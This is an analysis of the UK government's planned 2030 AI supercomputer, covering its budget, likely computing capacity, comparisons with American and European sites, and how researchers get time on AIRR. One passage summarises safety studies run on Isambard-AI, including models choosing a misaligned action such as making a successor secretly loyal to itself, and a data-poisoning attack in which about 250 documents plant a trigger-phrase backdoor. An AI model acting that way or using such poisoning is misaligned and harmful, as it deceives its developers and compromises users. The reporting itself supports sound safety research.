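On this measure, the newest American sites get no more computing from a megawatt than Isambard-AI does in Bristol. Isambard-AI provides at least 1,090 H100-equivalents per megawatt of its power supply, compared with about 1,000 for the American sites in the table. This is partly because Isambard-AI's chips run at modest power with very efficient cooling, and partly because newer chips have gained most in 4-bit arithmetic, which H100-equivalents apparently leave out. If the 2030 machine used today's chips, its speed would therefore exceed Isambard-AI's only roughly in proportion to its power supply.

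### An estimate from the budget

Epoch AI put the typical cost of a large AI data centre in late 2025 at $44 million per megawatt of IT power. Computing hardware accounts for $30 million of that, and the land, building, electrical equipment and cooling for the other $14 million. At that rate, the £750 million budget (about $1 billion) would buy 23 MW of IT power. That is enough for about 27,000 H100-equivalents, roughly five times the computing capacity of Isambard-AI.

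Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports other cost estimates of $35 million per megawatt from the research firm Bernstein and $50 million to $60 million from Nvidia. $1 billion would pay for 29 MW at Bernstein's estimate and 17 to 20 MW at Nvidia's. Costs may have risen since then. EMARKETER's *Big Tech’s AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand* reports that Amazon increased its 2026 budget by $20 billion partway through the year and blamed the price of memory.

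The prices Britain has paid for its own machines support the estimate. Isambard-AI cost about £41,000 per H100-equivalent, including its data centre, and at that price £750 million would buy 18,000. Zenith cost about £24,000 per H100-equivalent, so the same money would buy 31,000, but that price probably does not include a new building.

Tax could reduce all these figures. DSIT asked potential hosts to include VAT, a 20 per cent sales tax, in their costs. If the £750 million also has to cover VAT that nobody can reclaim, it will buy a sixth less.

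At Epoch AI's prices, the budget would buy IT equipment that draws 23 MW, which needs a site of about 27 MW. A host with only 20 MW could not power all of that equipment, while a host with 30 MW would have some power to spare. DSIT's power range therefore fits its budget well, which suggests that officials made a similar calculation.

The general-purpose hardware will be much smaller, because the £350 million also has to pay for the data centre. At Epoch AI's prices, the building and its equipment would cost about £175 million for a 20 MW site and £260 million for a 30 MW one. That would leave £175 million at the smaller site, enough for about 9,300 H100-equivalents of today's hardware, or £90 million at the larger one, enough for about 4,800. With the larger site, the part of the machine that can train models would be slightly smaller than Isambard-AI.

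### How far later chips would change the result

DSIT will not buy all the hardware at once, and chips are getting faster. IT Pro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* cites Epoch AI research showing that performance per chip has been growing about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a chip bought three years from now would be about four times as fast as a current one. But newer chips also use more electricity, so performance per megawatt rises more slowly.

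Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028, and separately projects its IT power at 1,632 MW. These figures imply about 2,270 H100-equivalents per megawatt, 1.9 times the current level. This ratio is plausible for phase 1 of the British machine because suitable chips already exist. Nvidia announced in November 2026 that it had shipped Vera Rubin, its latest system.

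Nobody can know the performance of the chips available for phase 2. If they improve on those of 2028 by the same factor of 1.9, they will provide about 4,300 H100-equivalents per megawatt. The power supply would then allow:

| | Site power | H100-equivalents | Rated speed, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, with 2028 chips | Up to 10 MW | Up to 19,000 | Up to 73 exaFLOPS |
| Added in phase 2, with 2030 chips | 10 to 20 MW | 36,000 to 72,000 | 140 to 275 exaFLOPS |
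| Full machine | 20 to 30 MW | 55,000 to 90,000 | 210 to 350 exaFLOPS |

Money is more likely than electricity to limit the machine's size with these later chips. Bernstein thought that Nvidia's higher cost figure reflected future, more expensive generations. At $55 million per megawatt, £750 million would pay for an 18 MW site with about 48,000 H100-equivalents. If the cost stayed at Epoch AI's 2025 level, the same money would pay for 27 MW and about 81,000 H100-equivalents. A reasonable central estimate for the full machine is about 60,000 H100-equivalents, or about 230 exaFLOPS, but this could be wrong by a third in either direction even if the project goes to plan.

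At 230 exaFLOPS, the machine would provide a little over half of the government's target of 420 AI exaFLOPS by 2030. AIRR's existing machines could add at most about 29 exaFLOPS, so to meet the target the government would have to find the rest elsewhere or measure performance in 4-bit arithmetic.

The general-purpose part would also benefit from waiting. If its hardware came from the 2028 generation at the same price per megawatt, the £90 million to £175 million would buy 9,000 to 18,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.7 to 3.2 times Isambard-AI. A host that already had a suitable building could double the upper figure, because almost all of the £350 million could then go on computers.

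The specialised chips are hard to measure in H100-equivalents because that unit measures arithmetic, while the main advantage of a chip such as Fractile's is how fast it reads a model's parameters from memory. If the £400 million buys chips that generate text ten times as cheaply as GPUs, the machine will do far more inference than the figure of 60,000 H100-equivalents implies, but it will do much less if the chips fail.

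### What the American companies spend

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta expect to spend a combined $720 billion to $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a tally of their financial results. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) gives the same figures for Amazon and Microsoft. The last column shows how quickly each company spends the equivalent of the 2030 machine's entire budget.

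| Company | Capital spending expected in 2026 | Time to spend $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | 40 hours |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | 44 hours |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | 52 hours |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | 63 hours |
| All four | $720–740 billion | 12 hours |

Some of this money is not for AI. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter. About 65 per cent of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure that quarter went to servers and networking, and the rest to data centres. Even if only half of the four companies' spending were for AI, they would spend the equivalent of the British budget in a day.

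Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre equipment in the 13 weeks to 25 October 2026, or $1.18 billion a day. The £750 million that Britain will spend over about four years equals roughly 20 hours of those sales.

The gap in spending is widening. The same four companies spent $224 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, according to Quartz. Fitzgerald thinks they are likely to spend $1 trillion in 2027, which would be a thousand times the budget of the 2030 machine. Microsoft recently cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion, five times the cost of the British project, because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity.

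Investors could still force the companies to slow down. Fitzgerald calculates that the four generated $62 billion in cash after capital spending in the latest twelve months, 70 per cent less than a year earlier. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more than they brought in during the third quarter. Chittum reports that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 per cent in a day after its results.

### The largest sites today

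The largest known AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's figures for the five sites with the most electrical capacity are:

| Site | Owner | IT power | H100-equivalents | Compared with Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 270 times |
| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 150 times |
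| Stargate Abilene | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 190 times |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | 140 times |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 140 times |

These estimates change quickly. In early November, Epoch AI put the IT power of Colossus 2 at about 946 MW. Within weeks the estimate rose by 300 MW, more than ten times the IT power of the 2030 machine. The increase may reflect new equipment or better evidence.

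Epoch AI tracks 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts, more than 600 times the British machine's maximum. For the United States, the list normally includes only sites that will reach about 100 MW, so a machine of 20 to 30 MW would be too small to appear. Many smaller data centres are missing, so the companies own more capacity than these totals show.

Europe also has larger commercial sites. At Sines in Portugal, the British company Nscale runs a data centre for Microsoft that had about 32,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026, slightly more than the 2030 machine would have with today's chips. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 470,000 by the end of September 2027, several months before the first part of the British machine opens.

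### Capacity due in 2028 and later

American companies have started building sites much larger than these. According to Epoch AI, the largest planned sites, with their final IT power, are Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin (2,263 MW), New Carlisle (1,925 MW), OpenAI's Stargate in New Mexico (1,750 MW) and Hyperion (1,632 MW), all due for completion in 2028. Colossus 2 should reach 1,531 MW in 2027. Together, these five would have about 9,100 MW, more than 360 times the IT power of the 2030 machine.

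Quartz reported that OpenAI's Stargate programme as a whole had reached about 7 gigawatts of planned capacity, out of a target of 10. Quartz also cited a McKinsey estimate that companies will need to invest $5.2 trillion in data centres by 2030.

The companies' legal commitments are a better guide than their announcements. Fitzgerald reports that at the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion in future purchases and $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that these commitments extend beyond 2031. They cover energy and inventory as well as computing, so they cannot be converted directly into a number of chips. Meta had agreed to $279 billion of future data-centre leases by the middle of the year, 53 per cent more than three months earlier. It will start paying to lease a site in Texas in 2028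 and one in Louisiana in 2029.

These sites are also built faster. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years. In its 2025 survey, Epoch AI found that the time from the start of construction to a full gigawatt ranged from one year to 3.6 years. The British government has allowed 34 to 45 months for a site with about a fortieth of that power, but that includes choosing a host and buying the chips, while Epoch AI counts only from the start of construction.

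### How the gap changes by 2030

According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre in August 2024 had about 80,000 H100-equivalents, and the record has since doubled every seven months. The central estimate puts the 2030 machine at three-quarters the size of that 2024 data centre. The whole national target of 420 exaFLOPS is about 109,000 H100-equivalents, close to the size of SpaceXAI's first Colossus in September 2024, and Colossus 2 already has more than 13 times as many.

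The ratio between the largest public AI machine in Britain and the largest site in America may not change much:

| | Largest British public AI machine | Largest US site | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | Isambard-AI: 5,448 | Colossus 2: 1,475,000 | 270 to 1 |
| Early 2028 | Phase 1: up to 19,000 | Hyperion: 3.7 million (projected) | At least 195 to 1 |
| Early 2030 | Full machine: about 60,000 | About 15 million, if the record doubles every year from 2028 | About 250 to 1 |

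The American figure for 2030 is the least certain in the table. If the record for the largest site kept doubling every seven months after 2028, it would reach 40 million H100-equivalents, about 660 times the British machine. With the chips assumed for 2030, such a site would need more than 9 gigawatts, four times the IT power of the largest site that Epoch AI lists, so growth will probably slow. If nobody built anything larger than Hyperion's projected size, the ratio would fall to about 60 to 1.

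The 2030 machine will thus let Britain roughly keep pace with the growth of American sites, which will remain a few hundred times as large. Without it, the ratio would widen to several thousand to one, because Isambard-AI will not grow beyond its 5,448 accelerators. On the slower forecast, an American site would be about 2,700 times as large as Isambard-AI in 2030.

Comparing whole data centres exaggerates the difference in computing available to researchers. The American companies built much of their capacity to serve paying customers, and Epoch AI notes that operators can divide a site among many users and tasks. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI computing for research, training and serving customers combined. About 15 million H100-equivalents had been delivered worldwide by then, so its share was roughly 1.5 million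 to 2.3 million. A tenth of that would still be more than twice the size of the planned British machine.

Better software can also let the same number of chips do more work. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6 times, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Each unit of computing therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. British researchers can benefit from these gains without buying anything, although the American companies benefit too.

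### A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations

The number of operations needed to train a leading model is another way to judge the machine's size. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, the total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives scores. A reply to the post pointed out that Kaplan said only "most", so Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

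At its rated 21 exaFLOPS, Isambard-AI would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 55 days, but it cannot train at that speed. Nvidia's rating assumes that half the numbers in the calculation are zeros, arranged so that the chip can skip them. Most training does not meet that condition, which halves the speed to about 10.8 exaFLOPS. Developers also do much of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, which halves the speed again to 5.4 exaFLOPS. Large training runs typically achieve about 40 per cent of that because chips wait for data and for each other. That leaves around 2.2 exaFLOPS for the whole machine, or 0.4 petaFLOPS for each H100-equivalent.

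| System, used for nothing else | H100-equivalents | Time for 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 18 months |
| General-purpose part of the 2030 machine | 9,000 to 18,000 | 5 to 11 months |
| 2030 machine, if every chip could train | 60,000 | 7 weeks |
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 2 days |

Training with 8-bit numbers could cut these times by up to half. Breakdowns and restarts would lengthen them, particularly for a run lasting many months.

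The third row shows that £750 million could in principle buy a machine able to train a model on the scale of most 2026 Claude releases, but the government has chosen not to build one. A chip used for training has to run the model's calculation backwards and store many intermediate results. To make room for faster text generation, designers of inference chips leave out much of what this requires, so most of the planned machine's specialised hardware would sit idle during a training run.

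Sharing the machine would rule out such a run even if all the chips were suitable. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 70 million GPU-hours on chips like Isambard-AI's. That is 50 times the largest award in UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, and slightly more than start-ups requested from Sovereign AI in three months. To provide that much computing time, officials would have to suspend hundreds of projects for one model that might be out of date when finished.

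The largest award, 1.4 million GPU-hours, still provides about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a team could train a model with 30 billion parameters on 11 trillion tokens. Many research projects need far less because they adapt a finished model or study a small one. The inference chips would help with other work, such as running an open model over a large collection of papers or testing thousands of AI agents.

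Comparing single training runs also understates a large laboratory's advantage, because developers test many designs at a smaller scale before choosing one and need more computing to serve the finished model. In November 2025, Epoch AI calculated that the largest run two years later could use 2.5 million H100-equivalents if trends continued. In 100 days, that many chips would perform more than 80 times 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Kaplan's figures suggest that good models can need far less computing than such projections implied, but a company with Colossus 2 could still attempt dozens of runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations while Britain completed one.

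### Public research machines in Europe and the United States

The closest equivalents of the 2030 machine are other public supercomputers, which are also shared among many research groups. JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, is Europe's largest. EuroHPC JU's *Our Supercomputers* gives its peak as 1,226 petaFLOPS in 64-bit arithmetic, more than four times Isambard-AI's, and lists it as fifth in the world in June 2026. It has about 24,000 Nvidia accelerators of the same type as Isambard-AI's. Germany therefore already has a machine about as large as £750 million would buy at today's prices.

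The United States has three public machines of a similar class. El Capitan in California uses about 30 MW and Frontier in Tennessee about 25 MW, according to the TOP500 list, while Aurora in Illinois uses about 39 MW. El Capitan mainly serves nuclear weapons research, but scientists can apply for time on the other two.

| Machine | Power | Accelerators | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 machine (UK) | 20 to 30 MW for the site | Equivalent to about 60,000 H100s (estimate) | AI, especially inference |
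| JUPITER (Germany) | About 16 MW | About 24,000 Nvidia GH200 | Simulation and AI |
| Frontier (US) | About 25 MW | About 37,900 AMD MI250X | Open science |
| El Capitan (US) | About 30 MW | About 44,500 AMD MI300A | Nuclear weapons research |

The British machine belongs among the largest public research computers now running when measured by power, which gives some support to the government's claim that it will be one of the most advanced in the world. It may never appear near the top of the TOP500, though, because the ranking's test needs 64-bit arithmetic, which inference chips generally do not provide.

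The British machine will compare less favourably by 2030, when the existing machines will be old and other governments will have bought new ones. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy announced Solstice, a planned system of 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell accelerators at Argonne National Laboratory. Each Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so Solstice would be about four times the size of the British machine. Oracle and Nvidia are partners in the project, and the project's terms will determine how much of the system ordinary researchers can use.

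Europe is spreading its money over several computers. In September 2026, EuroHPC chose the French company Bull to build LUMI-AI in Finland for €387.8 million, or about £337 million (Kelly, 2026, *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*). This was the sixth computer contract in EuroHPC's "AI Factories" programme, which gives small firms and start-ups access to public machines. LUMI-AI will use AMD's MI430X accelerators, and its host already runs a large data centre on the site.

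Finland's LUMI-AI contract is worth nearly as much as the £350 million that Britain has set aside for both general-purpose hardware and a data centre. LUMI-AI could therefore give researchers more general-purpose accelerators than the 2030 machine will, even though the British project costs more than twice as much. Britain would have more specialised inference hardware if its three suppliers deliver.

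## What British researchers can use before the machine opens

Isambard-AI's director, Simon McIntosh-Smith, said in summer 2026 that the machine was already full all the time. He was speaking on *Node to Node*, a Bristol Centre for Supercomputing podcast marking the machine's first year. Until the first part of the 2030 machine opens, researchers who need more than AIRR can give them have to rent computers, share smaller university machines, find a company to work with or pay to use finished models.

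### How to get time on AIRR

The way in depends mainly on how much computing a project needs:

| Route | Who can apply | Largest award | Accelerators it keeps running | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in universities, companies and public bodies | 10,000 GPU-hours in three months | 5 | Open |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized firms | 20,000 GPU-hours in three months | 9 | Open |
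| AI Open Access | Universities, companies and public bodies | 1.4 million GPU-hours in six or twelve months | 160 over a year | Closed on 17 July 2026 |
| Sovereign AI | Selected start-ups | 1 million GPU-hours | 114 if spread over a year | First round closed |

Gateway is meant for newcomers and for testing code before a larger application. According to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, one member of the delivery team gives each application a light review and puts it in one of three tiers. UKRI awards time every two weeks and expects successful applicants to have access about a month after they apply. If there isn't enough time for all the best applications, UKRI uses a partial lottery that gives priority to people who have never used AIRR. Rejected applicants have to apply again. A team that has used more than 90 per cent of its award can ask once for another 50 per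 cent, which brings the maximum to 15,000 GPU-hours.

The larger awards come through calls with fixed deadlines. For AI Open Access, the UK government made each applicant review up to five rival proposals, and anyone who missed the review deadline lost their own application. Applicants also had to show that they had used GPUs before and that their research depended on getting more. The call offered 8 million GPU-hours, enough for five awards of the maximum size or 160 of the minimum, 50,000. Projects could start on 24 August at the earliest, just over five weeks after the application deadline. When the government updated its guidance in late September, it gave no date for another round. A university team with a new idea can therefore get 10,000 GPU-hours within about a month, but may have to wait much longer to apply for 50,000.

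AIRR time is free, but it comes without money for staff or data. Companies, unlike universities, must also pay a share of their project's costs, because the law treats the computing as a subsidy. The free time can make up at most 70 per cent of the total cost for a small firm doing industrial research, and 25 per cent for a large company developing a product. All users sign binding access agreements, which the minister Lloyd told Parliament cover compliance with UK copyright law (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Officials can pause projects with the largest awards to make room for urgent national work.

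### Who gets the time

The government does not appear to have published how it divides time on the machines between academics, start-ups and its own programmes. The only public figure is for the University of Bristol, which hosts Isambard-AI and keeps around 5 per cent of it for its own research, TechInformed reports. That is about 2.4 million GPU-hours a year.

The budgets of the open calls give a rough idea of the rest. AI Open Access will use up to 17 per cent of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year. Earlier, UKRI offered 8 million GPU-hours in a call for AI in science, with awards of 200,000 to 1 million, and 2 million through a route called Innovator, with awards of up to 150,000. Applicants to those two calls could choose Dawn, the older Cambridge machine, so not all of that time came from Isambard-AI. Because companies could apply to all three calls, the totals do not show the academics'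 share.

Start-ups may now receive about as much. In April 2026 the government expected Sovereign AI to hand out computing "worth tens of millions of pounds" during the year, according to *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, a study run on Isambard-AI, assumed a price of $1.75, or about £1.31, per GPU-hour. At that price, £20 million of computing is about 15 million GPU-hours, nearly a third of Isambard-AI's yearly maximum. At twice the price, it would be a sixth. In June the government doubled the start-ups' allocation but did not give its size.

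The first six recipients were Prima Mente, Cosine, Cursive, Doubleword, Twig Bio and Odyssey. The computing is free, but some recipients gave the fund a right of first refusal on future investment, a condition that no university faces.

The AI Security Institute's share is also unpublished, and some of it goes to outsiders. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), Geodesic Research, a charity-funded group in Cambridge, thanked the institute for time on Isambard. UKRI also promised dedicated time to a group of research fellows, though higher-priority work could interrupt them (*Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource*).

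### How far demand exceeds supply

Start-ups requested 67 million GPU-hours from Sovereign AI in three months, an average of about 335,000 per application. That is more than Isambard-AI could supply in a year, even without stopping for maintenance. Even if the doubled allocation for start-ups came to 30 million GPU-hours, it would cover less than half of the hours requested. However, the three months followed the scheme's launch, so the requests probably include demand that had built up over years. Sovereign AI also chooses companies partly for their need for computing, which rewards large requests.

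There is no equivalent figure for academics. The official evaluation of AIRR counts only the university projects that were awarded time, and the hours that unsuccessful applicants requested are not public. The best evidence is indirect. According to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* (2026), every call for time on Isambard-AI has been oversubscribed, and the machine served around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year. If those projects had used every available hour, they would have averaged 48,000 GPU-hours each. Several used hundreds of thousands, so the typical project must have used far less than that average.

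Emma Hindley, the official in charge of public computing, said in the Bristol podcast that the evaluation dates from before the machine filled up. Its figures therefore understate the current pressure on the machine. McIntosh-Smith wants more capacity and says Bristol has a site next to Isambard-AI with a route to 50 MW of power. That is more than the whole 2030 machine needs and puts Bristol in a stronger position than the university's existing supply suggests, but the connection is not yet in place.

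### What projects have done with their time

The amounts of computing behind the University of Bristol's examples differ by a factor of more than 2,000:

| Project | GPU-hours | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Air pollution, University of Manchester with Nvidia | About 400 | Adapting a European weather model to map UK pollution at a resolution of 2 to 3 km |
| FinText, University of Manchester and UCL | 50,000 | Over 600 forecasting models for financial data |
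| Human movement, University of Bristol | 180,000 | Models that recognise fine detail in first-person video |
| UK-LLM, UCL | Over 500,000 | Language models for Welsh, Irish, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish |
| Prima Mente, with Imperial College London | 1 million | A model of the biology of dementia |

The pollution project used a computer with eight GPUs for two days. It needed so little computing because it started from a model that Nvidia had already trained. FinText, by contrast, trained its own models on data from 94 countries to test whether general-purpose forecasting models work on financial markets without special training. The models trained on financial data did better, and the team has published them for others to use.

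Prima Mente's figures are harder to reconcile. The University of Bristol describes a model with 100 billion parameters that learned from 80 trillion tokens. If the model used every parameter for every token, training would take about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, more than thirty times what a million GPU-hours can provide. The figures are consistent only if the model uses about 3 billion parameters per token, or if the training run covered a small part of the data. The company wants to use the model to distinguish some 25 subgroups of Alzheimer's disease, but the university gives no results yet. Public ownership of the computer mattered to this project because the data come from NHS patients.

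In AI safety, a Geodesic Research study by Tice and colleagues tested whether language models behave badly partly because their training text contains so much about AI behaving badly. The researchers compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens, and varied only what the text contained about AI. They trained one model on ordinary text and removed most discussion of AI from the second model's data. They added invented articles and stories, about 1 per cent of the total, to the data for the other two, with AI systems acting well in one case and badly in the other.

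They then described difficult situations to the models and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what the AI's developers or users would want. For example, an AI might have to choose whether to make its successor loyal to its developers or secretly loyal to itself. The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time. Filtering out discussion of AI reduced this to 31 per cent, and adding stories of well-behaved AI reduced it to 9 per cent. Stories of badly behaved AI raised it to 51 per cent. The stories of well-behaved AI also reduced the rate from 40 to 6 per cent on questions for which the team had written no matching stories.

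Most of the benefit survived the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions, though scores on general ability tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. The evidence is limited because it comes from small models choosing between two written answers, which may reveal little about how a capable agent would act. The team also lacked the resources to repeat each training run and measure how much the results vary by chance.

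Each model took about 20,000 GPU-hours, worth $35,000 at the price the team assumed. A Gateway award would cover only half of one. The researchers also tried adding the good examples at the end, during one billion extra tokens of training on a finished model. After the instruction training, that model chose the misaligned action 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent when the examples were included from the start. At the same training speed, the extra billion tokens would take about 40 GPU-hours, so a researcher with a downloaded model and a Gateway award could run well over a hundred such experiments. Small awards can therefore support serious safety research when someone else has already done the first stage of training.

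A second safety project on Isambard-AI brought together the AI Security Institute, the American company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. They studied how many harmful documents an attacker would have to slip into a model's training data to create a backdoor, a hidden weakness that a particular phrase can trigger. About 250 documents were enough across a wide range of model sizes, according to the University of Bristol, although researchers had assumed that larger models would need proportionally more. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) credits the machine but does not give the hours used.

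### AIRR Cloud

The government's main plan for adding capacity before 2028 is to rent it. An early version, in DSIT's *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* (2025), combined a fixed amount of cloud computing with extra GPUs on demand. Users would apply through the same website they use for Isambard-AI.

The contract is worth an estimated £214.4 million before VAT and £250 million with it, according to DSIT's *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* (2026), a February notice to suppliers. If that £250 million and the £750 million for the 2030 machine both come from the extra £1 billion promised to AIRR, they would use all of it. DSIT planned to run the contract from 23 June 2026 to 31 March 2029, with a possible extension to 31 March 2030. The 2030 machine should be complete in the financial year that ends that day, so the extension could give researchers rented computers to use until the full service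 opens, even if it opens at the end of its window. Without the extension, they could lose the rented capacity up to a year before then.

DSIT wanted a single company to manage the service. Only companies on Lot 6 of Technology Services 4, an existing government list, could compete. The winner would hire cloud providers as subcontractors and could also use its own computers. DSIT's notice named no cloud providers and did not require them to be British-owned, so both American hyperscalers and specialist firms could take part.

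The start date had already moved from May to June, but the service did not start in June either. DSIT's July call for hosts still listed AIRR Cloud as a future addition, and Hindley described it the same way that summer.

The number of accelerators the contract could keep running depends mostly on the rental price, which varies with the chip, the length of the commitment and the market. The table uses the $1.75 that Tice and colleagues assumed and two higher prices for illustration. The calculations are based on a budget of about $286 million (£214.4 million), with a fifth set aside for management, storage and user support and the rest spread from January 2027 to March 2030.

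| Price per GPU-hour | GPU-hours in total | Accelerators running continuously |
|---|---|---|
| $1.75 | 131 million | 4,600 |
| $2.50 | 91 million | 3,200 |
| $3.50 | 65 million | 2,300 |

AIRR Cloud could therefore add the equivalent of two-fifths to five-sixths of Isambard-AI for just over three years. If its accelerators were of the same generation as Isambard-AI's, they would contribute 9 to 18 AI exaFLOPS, or 2 to 4 per cent of the 2030 target. This would still be a large improvement for researchers, since even the lowest estimate comes to 20 million GPU-hours a year, more than the three large open calls offered combined.

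The government started with a small trial in July 2026, inviting small and medium-sized firms to apply for up to £400,000 each in cloud credits. There were about 20 places, with a ballot if too many good applications came in. The *Cloud access call* (2026) was open for one week, and university researchers could not apply. At $1.75 per GPU-hour, the maximum award would buy about 300,000 GPU-hours, 15 times what the same firm could get through Rapid Access. Engineers at the Hartree Centre, a public computing laboratory, help the winners use the credits.

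### Other machines, companies and finished models

Outside AIRR, the choice of route affects what kind of research people can do, as well as how much. Some research needs only a model's answers, but researchers need the model's weights, also called parameters, to examine what happens inside it or to change it.

| Route | Access to weights | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| AIRR or a university cluster | Full, for open models and the team's own | Size of the award and the queue |
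| Rented cloud or cloud credits | Full, for open models and the team's own | Money, or the expiry of the credits |
| Partnership with a company | Whatever the company agrees to | The company's interests and secrecy |
| Paid access to a finished model | Usually none | The provider's terms, prices and decisions |

University clusters give researchers the most freedom, but few have enough modern accelerators to train a large model. UKRI also awards time on regional machines, usually each spring and autumn, according to Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*. One of these machines, Bristol's conventional supercomputer Isambard 3, suits simulations and data preparation better than training neural networks. UKRI's calls for applications are for research organisations, so a start-up would need a university partner.

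Cloud credits and company grants can fill gaps, but the provider chooses whom to support. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which trained a model on historical text, combined time on Isambard-AI with a research award from Amazon and several public and charitable grants. Such combinations are useful to teams with a strong record. A new group may find it easier to win a Gateway lottery than to interest a large company.

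A partnership can give researchers access to the knowledge and data of people who build leading models, which public computing can't provide. In the poisoning study, for example, Anthropic's researchers could help design a test relevant to commercial training. But the company decides what to share, and researchers who want to publish criticism of its products may prefer not to work with it.

Paid access is the quickest way to use the most capable models. A researcher sends a prompt over the internet and pays for the tokens processed, without applying for access or managing accelerators. This is enough for reading papers, writing code or comparing how models behave. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model but don't give them the altered weights. Providers also commonly forbid customers from using model output to develop competing models. For its work on learned neologisms, Geodesic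 Research used credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to have their models write training text and grade answers, and ran the experiments that needed control of the weights on Isambard.

A provider can also withdraw a model at any time. In June 2026, Hazell writes, Anthropic switched off its two most powerful models for all customers, days after launching them, because a US government order banned foreign nationals from using them. The company has since put a successor on general release, but a British team in the middle of a study would have had to stop or switch models, which can alter the results.

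As a partial substitute, the University of Bristol plans an inference service, described in *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*, that would let researchers send prompts to models running on Isambard-AI. If it runs open models, no foreign provider could switch the service off, and researchers who needed to examine a model's internals could download the same weights. The service will have to share Isambard-AI's accelerators with existing users, so until AIRR Cloud or the first phase of the 2030 machine opens, accelerators used to answer prompts will be unavailable for training.

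## What the lead time costs, compared with buying now or renting

Spending £750 million in stages, in 2028 and 2030, should buy about two and a half times as much computing as spending it today. But researchers would have less computing to use until 2030 than if the government spent it all now. Renting would avoid the wait for a building, but at current prices it would provide the least computing in total.

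### One budget spent in three ways

A simple model compares the options by giving each £1.125 billion (about $1.5 billion). A government that buys spends £750 million on computers and a building, and £375 million on running them for five years, the same ratio as at Isambard-AI. A government that rents spends the whole sum on computing time. The model assumes ordinary accelerators that are always in use, measures them in H100-equivalents, and ignores interest.

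The model's key input is how much more computing the same money buys each year. Epoch AI estimates that the average performance per dollar of AI chips rose by 49 per cent a year between 2023 and 2025 after inflation, with a likely range of 36 to 66 per cent. The model uses the figure before adjusting for inflation, 45 per cent a year, because the British budget is a fixed sum of cash. It applies the same gain to the building, because newer chips also do more work per megawatt.

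In the model, buying now means paying today's prices for a machine that starts in January 2027. The staged option roughly follows DSIT's timetable, with a third of the money spent on hardware that starts in January 2028 and the rest on hardware that starts in January 2030. All hardware lasts five years. The rental price is $2.74 an hour, which is what customers of specialist cloud companies were paying for an H100 in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53. The government spreads its rental budget evenly from 2027 to 2034.

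The totals are in accelerator-years, where one accelerator-year is one H100-equivalent running for a year:

| | Buy now | Buy in stages | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators running in 2027 | 27,000 | None | 7,800 |
| In 2028 and 2029 | 27,000 | 13,000 | 7,800 |
| In 2030 and 2031 | 27,000 | 68,000 | 7,800 |
| Total delivered by the end of 2029 | 81,000 | 26,000 | 23,000 |
| By the end of 2031 | 135,000 | 162,000 | 39,000 |
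| By the end of 2034 | 135,000 | 340,000 | 62,000 |

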